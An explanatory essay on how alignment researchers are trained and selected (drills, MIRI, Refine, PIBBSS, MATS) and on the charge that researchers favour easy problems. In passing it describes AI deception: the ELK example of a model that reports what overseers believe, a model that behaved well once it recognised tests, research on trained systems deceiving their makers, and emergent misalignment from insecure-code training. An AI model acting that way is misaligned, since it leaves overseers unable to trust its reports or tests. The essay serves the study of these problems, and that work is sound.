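At the end of the first dialogue, Coral describes a drill that she calls a "screwy piece of advice that's probably not going to work". You write down the story of why a system is safe and check that it includes all its factual assumptions. Then you ask whether you really believe each one.

The assumptions have to be neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because that just assumes the attacker fails. Amber tries "too hard to guess" and then "high-enough entropy" (entropy measures how unpredictable a password is), but "too hard" and "enough" still depend on what the designer wants. Coral was hoping for two statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits means about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right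 one.

She then breaks down the second statement. The system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 800 billion guesses.

All three facts concern an attacker who uses the login page. An attacker who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machine. At ten billion guesses a second, which is realistic for a fast hash, he could try all 10¹⁵ passwords in about 31 hours. So the limit of a trillion guesses depends on nobody reading the file, which is the assumption hashing was meant to remove. Designers usually deal with this by choosing a deliberately slow hash. Coral does not mention the problem, but her drill is a good way to find it.

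ARC's search for counterexamples, which it applied to its contest entries, also works as a drill for two people. A builder proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker looks for a story in which that method fails. The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely, so the builder has to change the method even if the failure seems improbable. Then the breaker tries again. One person can also play both parts in turn.

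ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, but a thief could trick the camera into showing a diamond that is no longer there. The AI may know that this has happened, and its makers want it to tell them. One round goes like this:

1. The builder collects 10,000 cases in which people are certain what happened, asks the AI each time whether the diamond is still there, and trains it to answer correctly.
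2. The breaker imagines an AI that learns to say whatever a person watching the video would believe. In all 10,000 cases that person was right, so this AI scores as well as an honest one. When a thief fools the camera, it says that the diamond is safe.
3. The builder gives people better tools, with which they uncover 500 tricks that the video alone would not reveal, and adds these to the training.
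4. The breaker imagines an AI that learns to say what a person with those tools would believe. It gets all 10,500 cases right and still gives the wrong answer when a trick is too good for the tools.

The drill gives quick feedback, because a partner can usually tell within minutes whether a story breaks the method. It also makes learners come up with problems themselves. But it still gives them a cue, because they always know there is a flaw to look for. They may also learn one pattern and repeat it. Both breaks above use the same idea, an AI that predicts people's beliefs instead of reporting the facts. Someone who has learned this idea could break many proposals without being able to think of a different kind of failure.

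Newcomers can also practise with written exercises, such as those by the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Vivek Hebbar. Ngo published a few dozen in 2022, ranging from standard facts about machine learning to open research questions. Exercise writers usually state where the difficulty lies, so exercises are probably better practice for judging and solving problems than for noticing them.

None of these drills seems to have had a controlled trial, though one would not be very hard to run. An organiser could randomly assign volunteers to spend a few weeks either proposing and breaking plans or reading for the same number of hours, then give them all unfamiliar plans without saying that anything was wrong. With 60 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from the three-minute training. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations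 as reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group, probably more than a field this small could recruit.

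## Training programmes for alignment researchers

Yudkowsky did not explain in his list how he tried to replace himself, but some of the effort is public. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote hundreds of essays on how to reason well, partly in the hope that some readers would become able to work on AI. Some readers later set up or joined training programmes, whose organisers disagreed about what a new researcher most needs. Some programmes emphasised general reasoning and MIRI's view of the problem, while others looked for people with unusual backgrounds or relied on experienced mentors.

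### Rationality workshops and MIRI's summer school

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which people close to MIRI started in 2012, taught reasoning techniques in workshops that lasted about four days and cost roughly $4,000 a person. In one exercise, participants imagined that a plan of theirs had failed, worked out the most likely reason, and changed the plan to prevent it. They repeated this until a failure would have surprised them. This is good practice at finding faults in your own plans, although most of the plans were about careers, habits and other everyday matters. At the end of 2016, CFAR announced that it would focus on people who might help with AI safety.

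CFAR and MIRI also ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which began in 2015. The organisers looked for mathematical ability, required no formal qualifications, and interviewed applicants. One year's course was free and lasted 18 days, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. Participants practised technical research with MIRI staff and about 20 to 24 others. *AI Summer Fellows Program* lists CFAR's techniques and reasoning about "philosophically tricky problems" among the skills they were meant to gain.

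By 2019 the course took about two weeks. The announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, advertised several days of research on open questions and "a breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective on AI safety". This grounding could save newcomers a lot of reading, but it also gave them MIRI's list of difficulties before they had tried to make their own.

In 2018 MIRI reported that it and CFAR were running a new series of workshops for engineers. These became AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). One of the organisers, colm, wrote that the workshops lasted five days and took place about every two months. The summer programme was more mathematical and was aimed at people interested in embedded agency, MIRI's research on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

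AIRCS also helped MIRI find people to hire. The workshops stopped during the pandemic and did not resume, mainly because MIRI had discontinued some of the research programmes it was recruiting for. A workshop that is also a job interview may not be a good place to practise independent thinking, since participants who want the job have a reason to agree with their assessors.

In her 2020 essay *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon described talking to hundreds of people who were beginning to take superintelligence seriously. She thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion, and that it could leave people less able to use common sense. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilization and used to work at MIRI, wrote in 2021 that people at MIRI had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive,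 in case open discussion made it come sooner.

Neither account shows how common these experiences were. But people who are frightened or feel they cannot speak freely are probably less likely to question their teachers' view of the problem.

### The paper that began at a summer programme

The best evidence in favour of these early programmes is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Hubinger recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020) that he went to the MIRI Summer Fellows Program while a programming intern at MIRI. People there were talking about "optimization daemons", and he and some other participants decided to investigate the problem. On his résumé, he lists having the idea for the paper and organising the research group.

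The paper began at the programme, which supplied a topic and some collaborators, but the danger the paper described was already known. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) acknowledged that the paper's central distinction, between the goal a system is selected to achieve and the goal it actually pursues, "isn't new", and credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with raising similar concerns.

Hubinger and his four co-authors added an analysis of when training would produce such a system and which features of a system would make the problem easier or harder to solve. They also gave what they thought was the most detailed account so far of how such a system could deceive its makers. Researchers dispute whether the work was unprompted, but it went well beyond agreeing that a stated danger was real.

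The programme's effect on Hubinger himself is harder to judge. Before he attended, he had written two programming languages, run an effective altruism club at his college and read many of Yudkowsky's essays, and MIRI had already taken him on as an intern. He might well have found the topic without it. If the programme took about 20 people a year, around 100 had attended by 2019, and this is the only paper of its kind that people usually trace to it.

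### Refine's attempt to produce new directions

The programme closest in aim to item 41 was Refine, an incubator that the London company Conjecture ran in 2022. Adam Shimi, who led it, wanted researchers with radically different agendas of their own rather than people trained to follow established approaches. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) explains that the idea was to create more people like Christiano, Wentworth and Hubinger. He looked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds".

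Five people took part for about three months. They spent the first week on readings, discussions and exercises about how science progresses, including how some mistakes are productive. They then wrote up ideas and got feedback. Much of the discussion was about Shimi's way of stating the alignment problem and his advice on questioning the assumptions behind an approach.

By the end, two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing work. A third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this 0 out of 5 against his original target.

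He thought the programme had done some good. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several established researchers told him that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, though some had already been working on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

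Shimi blamed the failure partly on advertising through effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups. The applicants were similar in many ways, and he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who were ready to start on alignment immediately, could cope with the hardships of independent research, had ideas of their own and could learn from their mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one.

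He also thought participants should have begun with a quick tour of existing research and by looking for as many flaws as possible in accounts of the alignment problem. They eventually gained a good understanding, but by then he had spent much of his mentoring time working out how their ideas related to alignment at all.

A score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence that such training cannot work. Even an excellent programme, one that gave each participant a 10 per cent chance of finding a radically new direction, would have a 59 per cent chance of producing none from five people. The result only makes success rates above about 45 per cent unlikely. One commenter who knew the programme thought Shimi was too harsh, because most successes from even a perfect programme would probably be variations on existing approaches.

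Shimi had a more serious doubt about whether he had chosen the right target. Training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what researchers need to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. This might be the right choice for someone with no ideas of their own, or if there were plenty of time. But he had a plan for working on the question himself and thought he was worse at running programmes than most people who run them, so he decided not to run another cohort.

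People who can already find alignment problems unprompted have less time for research if they train others. If the field has very few such people, as Yudkowsky believes, using them as teachers is an especially large loss to research.

### Bringing in people from other fields

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) tries to solve the recruitment problem that Shimi described. Its organisers look for people who study intelligent behaviour in nature, such as biologists and social scientists, hoping they will see things that computer scientists miss. Shimi thought PIBBSS had brought together a more diverse group than other programmes but had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, especially the social sciences.

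The third PIBBSS summer fellowship ran from June to September 2024. In *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, the organisers concluded that taking more senior researchers had led to more sophisticated and complete work. A mentor described one result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do). That is respectable for someone new to the field. But PIBBSS was set up to bring in different perspectives on alignment, and a paper can be better than most in an established area without offering one.

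### How MATS chooses people and topics

MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, started in late 2021 and has become far larger than the other programmes. Fellows serve a 12-week apprenticeship in Berkeley or London, working on a project with an experienced mentor. Many then get funding for another 6 to 12 months. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors that summer. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its largest programme so far.

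MATS offers each fellow in the cohort starting in January 2027 a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. For a cohort of 120, this would come to about $5.2 million, excluding housing, food, travel and staff.

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 per cent in the summer of 2025. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, or 5.5 per cent, according to an analysis of the selection process by MATS (2026). Its published totals have also grown quickly, as shown by *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*:

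| Date of figures | People trained | Publications | Citations | Alumni working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | 446 | over 150 | over 7,400 | about 80% |
| Spring 2026 | 527 | over 200 | over 12,300 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 |
| September 2026 | 631 | over 220 | over 19,000 | 75% |

MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort in several stages. A language model screened the applications and graded those that passed. For people applying to do experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35 per cent for technical execution and 15 per cent for soft skills. The research score was multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant.

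If two applicants each score 80 for research and 70 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience gets 75 overall and the one with distant experience gets 59. This scoring is a sensible way to find people who can produce results in 12 weeks, but it marks down the kind of outsider Refine and PIBBSS were looking for. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* did encourage applications from talented people whom traditional routes may overlook.

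Mentors strongly influence what fellows work on. Each project group, or stream, centres on an agenda its mentors share. Applicants choose which streams to apply to, and the mentors then rank the applicants they want. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has called mentors its main client. He pointed out that they volunteer their time and that MATS cannot make them work with fellows they do not want. MATS can still influence topics by deciding which mentors to accept, and it took only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied for winter 2026.

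Fellows' research reflects their mentors' interests. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52 per cent of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. Critics say that programmes like this steer people towards easy problems. But a newcomer who works closely with an expert may also learn to choose good problems later.

Thomas Larsen took part in MATS in 2022 and 2023. His mentors were Wentworth and Soares, who both work on the theoretical side of alignment. Before the programme, he was studying an abstract mathematical theory because he liked mathematics, and he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He says MATS gave him a much deeper view of the problem and helped him concentrate on its most important parts. Yudkowsky would want this kind of change, but the account comes from a testimonial on the MATS website, and such testimonials are not a random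 sample of alumni views.

### What the selection data show

The MATS analysis found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who would get in but did not correlate with mentors' later ratings of their work. All the information in the applications combined explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in those ratings in three successive cohorts.

The coding test may still be useful, because MATS never saw how people with low scores would have done. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it might predict little about who plays best on a team where everyone is over two metres tall. The result does show that it is hard to tell who will do well among people who already look promising on paper.

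Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate her highly on the others, so the ratings mostly measure a single overall impression. MATS would therefore have trouble using them to tell whether fellows had become more independent, since a mentor who is pleased with a fellow will probably rate her highly on independence too.

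### Why successful alumni do not show that training works

Three quarters of MATS alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but MATS chose them from a large pool of people who wanted to do that. Nobody knows how many people the programme has added to the field, but suppose that 60 of every 100 fellows would have entered it anyway. The programme would then be responsible for 15 careers per 100 fellows, not 75. If employers could have filled ten of those 15 jobs with someone equally good, the field would have gained only five people.

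Alumni's own opinions do not settle how much difference MATS made. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those two answers mean different things, and only 46 per cent of alumni replied to the survey. Thirty per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated would probably have looked for another way into the field.

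In a later survey by MATS, which 123 alumni answered, the most common single benefit was improved research or technical skills, named by 32 people. But résumés, professional connections and mentors' references together received 75 mentions. These benefits are real, but they can help someone get a job without making her any better at finding flaws in a plan.

Publication records have a similar problem. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many former fellows have published since the programme. In the sixth cohort, 26 of the 42 fellows who did only the main programme had at least one publication, compared with 31 of the 33 who continued into the extension. The extra months of research surely helped, but MATS also chooses who gets an extension, so the stronger researchers may have been more likely to stay.

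A fair comparison needs people who were equally promising but did not attend. The best way to find them would be to admit 120 of 240 strong applicants by lottery. An easier way is to follow up applicants who only just missed a place and compare them with those who only just got one, since the two groups are usually about equally promising. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters proposed this after auditing 17 programmes, including MATS and PIBBSS. The audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), found that none of them had published any comparison group, even though they all score their applicants and have their contact details.

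There is some evidence that people near the cutoff really are comparable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who compared early impressions of 60 junior researchers with later ones. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Such a study would take a while. If 60 per cent of those just above the cutoff and 45 per cent of those just below it were working in the field 18 months later, the study would need about 170 people on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 30 people on each side per cohort, it would have to pool about six cohorts, from one programme or several.

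In the discussion, Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, even if many would have arrived eventually. He argued that a lottery could be harmful because AGI may be only a few years away, and the programme would be selecting slightly worse fellows and waiting 6 to 18 months for the results. Thomas-Walters answered that following up past applicants would not require changing any cohort and could also measure how quickly they found their first job.

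Another organiser objected that a comparison at the cutoff would miss the participants with the most impact. In his experience, the best three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and they are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters thought these people were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, in which case the study would help MATS decide whether to offer more places but not whether the programme should exist.

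AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-friendly programme that puts newcomers into project teams, has come closest to an outside check. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned from Arb Research, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Arb also researched the careers of 101 former participants and judged whether those who had moved into the field would have done so anyway. This is better than relying on survey answers, but it still depends on the assessors' judgment. ML4Good, which runs short courses, has since said it will try to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort.

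Even a perfect comparison of careers would not test the claim in item 41, because someone can work in alignment for years without noticing a difficulty that nobody has pointed out to her. To test it, the organisers would have to give fellows and narrowly rejected applicants the same unfamiliar plans and see who finds the flaws.

### Problems that fellows discovered

Two discoveries by people in and around MATS are better evidence of problem finding than any employment figure. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then MATS fellows, reported that certain strings of text made GPT-3 behave very strangely. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins had been studying how the model groups its tokens when they noticed some that seemed out of place. A few tokens, including one for a Reddit username, were in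 the vocabulary but had hardly ever appeared in the training text. When asked to repeat one of these, the model might output an unrelated word, an insult or a claim that it could not hear.

Emergent misalignment is closer to the difficulties on Yudkowsky's list. In 2025, a team that MATS says included its fellows trained a model on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the model's replies were then harmful or hostile. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included this one, and they rated it highly surprising.

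Neither group predicted its discovery. Each ran an experiment for another reason, saw an odd result and took it seriously. Many people would have ignored the result, so this skill is valuable, but it would not help with a problem that first appears in a system too dangerous to run. It is also unclear how much credit MATS deserves, since Owain Evans, an experienced researcher who mentors fellows, led the emergent misalignment team.

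Some of the research agendas that MATS says its fellows helped to develop started elsewhere. Wentworth introduced his project on natural abstractions in April 2021, months before MATS began. Johannes Treutlein's first paper from the programme, on using predictive models safely, had his mentor Hubinger as lead author. But Treutlein later joined Anthropic and helped to design and lead the 2025 hidden-objective experiment, which tested problem finding. MATS has never measured this ability in its own fellows.

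A newer retreat, the AFFINE alignment seminar, tries more directly to teach people to think about the hardest parts of the problem. Participants tutor one another, argue at whiteboards and look for new ways to frame alignment. Its organisers described the first seminar in *AFFINE* a month after it ended, which was too soon to know whether any participant would find a difficulty that the mentors had missed.

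## Streetlighting and the selection of researchers

Training programmes help decide who enters alignment research, and incentives then affect what those people work on. In item 38 of his list, Yudkowsky wrote that almost everyone in the field was there to tackle problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. He asked why they would take on something harder and fail at it if they could get funding that way. He thought another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

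Christiano, who rejected much of the list, partly agreed. He wrote that people gravitate to whatever research is most tractable and are not very picky about which problems it helps with. He also thought relatively few researchers were effectively focused on the technical problems most relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

John Wentworth, who had entered the corrigibility challenge, made the fullest version of the charge in December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He begins with a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", or choosing problems because they are easy rather than because humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. He had hoped the field would settle on shared questions and methods and then speed up, but had more or less given up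 by then.

He did not try to prove that streetlighting is common. He wrote that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages, and he linked to earlier arguments and apologised for speculating about people's motives. His post therefore mainly explains streetlighting and gives little evidence that it is common.

### How a field can drift without anyone changing their mind

Wentworth's main explanation for streetlighting is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a place on a training programme or a small grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's report and contest. She learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and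 funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter.

The process has four steps, of which the last is only implicit in Wentworth's account:

1. Entrants choose problems, some hard and some easy.
2. Funders and mentors reward visible results, which come more often from easy problems.
3. People with results stay, and most of the others leave.
4. Those who stayed choose the next entrants, and favour people who want to do similar work.

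Suppose 100 people enter, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Within a year, one in five of those on hard problems has results, compared with four in five of those on easy problems. Only people with results stay, and they choose 100 new entrants with the same split between hard and easy problems as their own.

| Round | Start on hard problems | Start on easy problems | Stay on hard problems | Stay on easy problems | Hard share of those who stay |
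|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| 3 | 6 | 94 | 1 | 75 | under 2% |

Nobody in this example switches problems or decides that the hard ones don't matter. Weaker selection has the same effect more slowly. If 60 per cent of people on hard problems and 80 per cent of those on easy ones had results each year, the share of people working on hard problems would fall from 50 to 19 per cent in five yearly rounds.

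The fourth step causes much of the drift. If half of each year's entrants worked on hard problems whatever their mentors preferred, and everyone faced the same test every year, the share of the whole field working on hard problems would settle at 20 per cent. So funders could limit the drift by reserving places for work on hard problems, even if they kept rewarding visible results.

The number of people working on hard problems can also grow while their share of the field falls. If the field grew tenfold and the share fell from 50 to 20 per cent, there would be four times as many of them. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people still do good work. Wentworth accepted this, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that the same had been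 true of research on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out.

Some researchers recognised the incentives from their own experience. One junior researcher had recently stopped grinding out papers, and would have stopped sooner if not for short-term grants, which require visible progress. Someone defending MATS agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to fund some of them for one or two years without six-month deadlines. These are anecdotes, but they match the second step closely.

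But funders also reward work on hard problems. ARC's contest paid for attempts on the problem that Alice abandons. One critic also thought Wentworth was massively overconfident about both of his examples. The theoretical objections to eliciting latent knowledge and to debate do not rule out a messier solution that works, so Alice may have given up too early. Whether or not she did, the field loses what she learned about why the problem is hard unless she writes it up. Several commenters wanted people to publish more of their failures for this reason.

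Wentworth applies the same model to AI companies. In his example, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, whose views are incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views might permit it on a loose reading. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through his company supports racing more than Paul does. This is a plausible account of why a company would prefer one adviser. But Sam would choose Paul whether Paul was right or wrong, so his choice isn't evidence about whether Paul is right.

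### Flinching from a blank wall

Wentworth does not think selection explains everything, because many newcomers turn to easier problems before anyone has judged their work. His third character, Carol, also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its makers rely on, which would hide problems and spoil the feedback they need for training and testing. She wonders whether people could do without accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem, but she has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier within seconds.

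She then finds a justification. She might add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it, say that she is only trying to make partial progress, or hope that near-term AI will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she just doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He says the first justification appeared very reliably in a workshop where participants had to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in one attempt.

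Carol is a difficult case for the generation test. If nobody had mentioned sensor tampering to her, she found a serious problem without a cue, as item 41 requires, but she contributes nothing to solving it. Noticing a problem and continuing to work on it when there is no obvious next step seem to be separate abilities, and the second may be rarer.

One commenter doubted that people flinch like this, since the field rewards anyone who presents an important new difficulty. Another replied that people had admitted it more openly five years earlier. They would say the real problems were too hard and they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something vaguely related to AI and safety that might get funding.

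Wentworth's account is hard to test because he expects someone who loses one justification to find another. A researcher who thought carefully about the hard problem and judged it a poor use of her time would say much the same things as Carol. An observer could perhaps tell the two apart by asking what each had tried before giving up and for how long.

### Physicists and a separate community

Wentworth blames much of this on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities. He thinks these clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who don't know enough to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. They wouldn't necessarily need a postdoc's qualifications, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing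 replaces years of technical study.

He later explained that he was thinking less of raw intelligence than of how much applied mathematics physicists know. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that worked there.

Someone on the MATS side disputed his account of recruitment, saying that only about 20 per cent of fellows in its last four or so cohorts had been undergraduates and that about half of the latest cohort were working professionals. Another commenter thought the hard parts of alignment needed an unusual willingness to stay confused more than they needed a physicist's skills, and noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a theory. A third asked whether physics postdocs make progress on the hard problems or just stay stuck on them for longer.

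That question has no good answer yet. Wentworth relied on his impression that many attendees at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, saw ways to attack the core problems and were doing so. People who choose to attend such a conference are not typical physicists. Yudkowsky's warning in item 40 about hiring people from fields with quick feedback would also apply to many physicists.

Wentworth wanted the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues would reward work on the core problems. In the numerical example, this would remove the fourth step, because mentors who had succeeded on easy problems would no longer choose the entrants.

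A separate community may also lose its critics. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist whose work MIRI has supported, respected MIRI's contributions but thought it had suffered from being an echo chamber and paying too little attention to earlier research. A physics doctoral student who read Wentworth's post asked how to get involved, and worried that MATS would lead to streetlight research. Some people advised the student to apply to MATS or PIBBSS anyway, to learn about the field and argue with other fellows. Others advised thinking about the problem from scratch and studying the existing field, if at all, as an anthropologist would study aliens.

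### Soares's review of research plans

For some of the detailed argument he left out, Wentworth linked to Nate Soares's review, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Soares asked whether each of several proposals would survive what he calls a sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work across many new situations but its alignment does not. Like Yudkowsky in item 15, he compares this with human evolution and the invention of birth control.

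One of the proposals Soares considered was Truthful AI, which he associated with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. He imagined developers training an AI to be truthful, then asking it whether it is plotting to deceive them. Soares asked how they would get truthfulness into the AI and keep it there after the turn. He compared this with the simpler task of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, but truthfulness depends on what the operators believe and what counts as manipulating them. Since nobody knows how to keep an AI aimed even at diamond, he concluded that the proposal assumes a solution to the hard problem.

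One of the people behind Truthful AI replied that it was meant to give society an institution that would help with later challenges, and to attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment, not to solve the hard part. They added that some of the hard parts of making an AI truthful would probably overlap with those of alignment. They accepted that Soares could blame them for working on something else, but denied that they had missed the point.

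They also said they could not see the hard part clearly, and that attacking it too early might lead to work that missed it altogether. They preferred to work on related questions and check back from time to time. Their model was the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who described surrounding a problem with theory, like a rising sea, until it gives way. A sensible person would say the same about a problem that nobody has stated well, though Wentworth might call it a justification for flinching, since Carol also says she is not attempting the full problem.

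By Soares's rough count, about four approaches attacked part of the hard problem, two others might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved it, and nine or more assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. MIRI supported the researchers behind three of the first four. Soares said this was no coincidence, because MIRI funds or offers to fund most people whose work he sees as attacking the hard problem. But an outsider cannot tell whether MIRI had found the right researchers or Soares was inclined to favour its approach.

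Soares did not think alignment was extraordinarily hard. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he said a big reason for his pessimism was that so few people were working on the central technical challenges. He wrote in the review that a hundred fairly uncorrelated attempts would make him more hopeful, even if he doubted each one. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 8 per cent with four attempts and 87 per cent with a hundred.

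This reasoning depends on the sharp left turn being real. Christiano replied that he had not seen enough specific approaches fail in the same way to believe in it as a common obstacle. He recommended finding and working on the hardest concrete difficulties that people can understand. Wentworth objected that this fails if making the problem concrete is itself the hard part. Christiano explained that by "concrete" he meant having examples of a difficulty and knowing why it defeats particular approaches, even without a formal statement of it. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

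### Whether the light is a bad place to look

One commenter had always sympathised with the drunk, who at least has a chance of finding his keys if they are under the lamp. Suppose that searching the right place finds the keys nine times in ten under the lamp, but only one time in ten in the dark park. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the keys are under the lamp, looking there succeeds 18 per cent of the time, and looking in the park 8 per cent. The park is better only if the chance that they are under the lamp is below 10 per cent.

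When many researchers already work on the easier problems, some should work on the harder ones even if progress there is harder, because the last few people added to the easier problems contribute very little. This is a more modest complaint than Wentworth's, and some of his critics accept it. They think work on current AI systems is valuable, but that an additional researcher might now do more good by working on theory.

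A reviewer who returned to the post a year later described much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting as "actually correct prioritization by tractability". Work on easy problems can also produce tools that help with harder ones. One commenter quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2017 that engineering usually comes before theory. For example, people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics.

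Work on existing models has also changed what people know about the risks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with suspecting a test, they saw misaligned behaviour in about 8 per cent of cases. Theorists had long predicted that an AI might behave well when watched, but Anthropic could not have learned from theory alone that its own tests had stopped working.

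Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered that Wentworth praised it but thought Wentworth's blanket dismissal of other work was unfair and uninformed. He called research on delegated oversight and debate vitally important, and thought frightening demonstrations probably influenced policy more than long theoretical essays. He agreed that theory is neglected and might be crucial, but thought antagonising everyone else would make it harder to argue for theory, and that any theory would eventually have to work on ordinary systems.

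Someone replied that Wentworth had deliberately left out his arguments, which does not mean he had none. Another asked what a researcher should do after explaining a fatal problem to tens or hundreds of newcomers, nearly all of whom then ignore it. This is a reasonable question, but it assumes the researcher is right about the problem.

Theorists disagree about which problems are core. One critic noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth relied on all differ, and that Christiano had written 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's. At least some of these theorists must therefore be wrong, and one who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem. People can also agree that the field is failing but disagree about the remedy. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues, much as Soares does, that current research is not on track, but it is optimistic and treats aligning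 superhuman systems as a solvable machine-learning problem.

### Two interpretability teams change course

Wentworth was less critical of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In his exchange with Gao, he said that much of the work was poor, but that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times more time than it seemed to have. Since then, two of the leading teams have moved away from the most ambitious version of interpretability.

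Google DeepMind's team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards fully reverse-engineering a network. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can read. Gietelink Oldenziel had called these an exciting part of mainstream research. The team made the autoencoders reproduce the original activity more accurately, but could not say how much a given improvement mattered. On practical tasks, the autoencoders often did no better than simpler methods, though they were good at revealing unexpected things inside a model. The team therefore gave them a lower priority.

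The team shares Wentworth's worry that researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress, but it recommends almost the opposite remedy. It says researchers should choose a task on today's models that gives clear feedback and represents an important problem, and should keep checking that the task still represents that problem. The team warns that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would score perfectly on a test but miss strategic deception.

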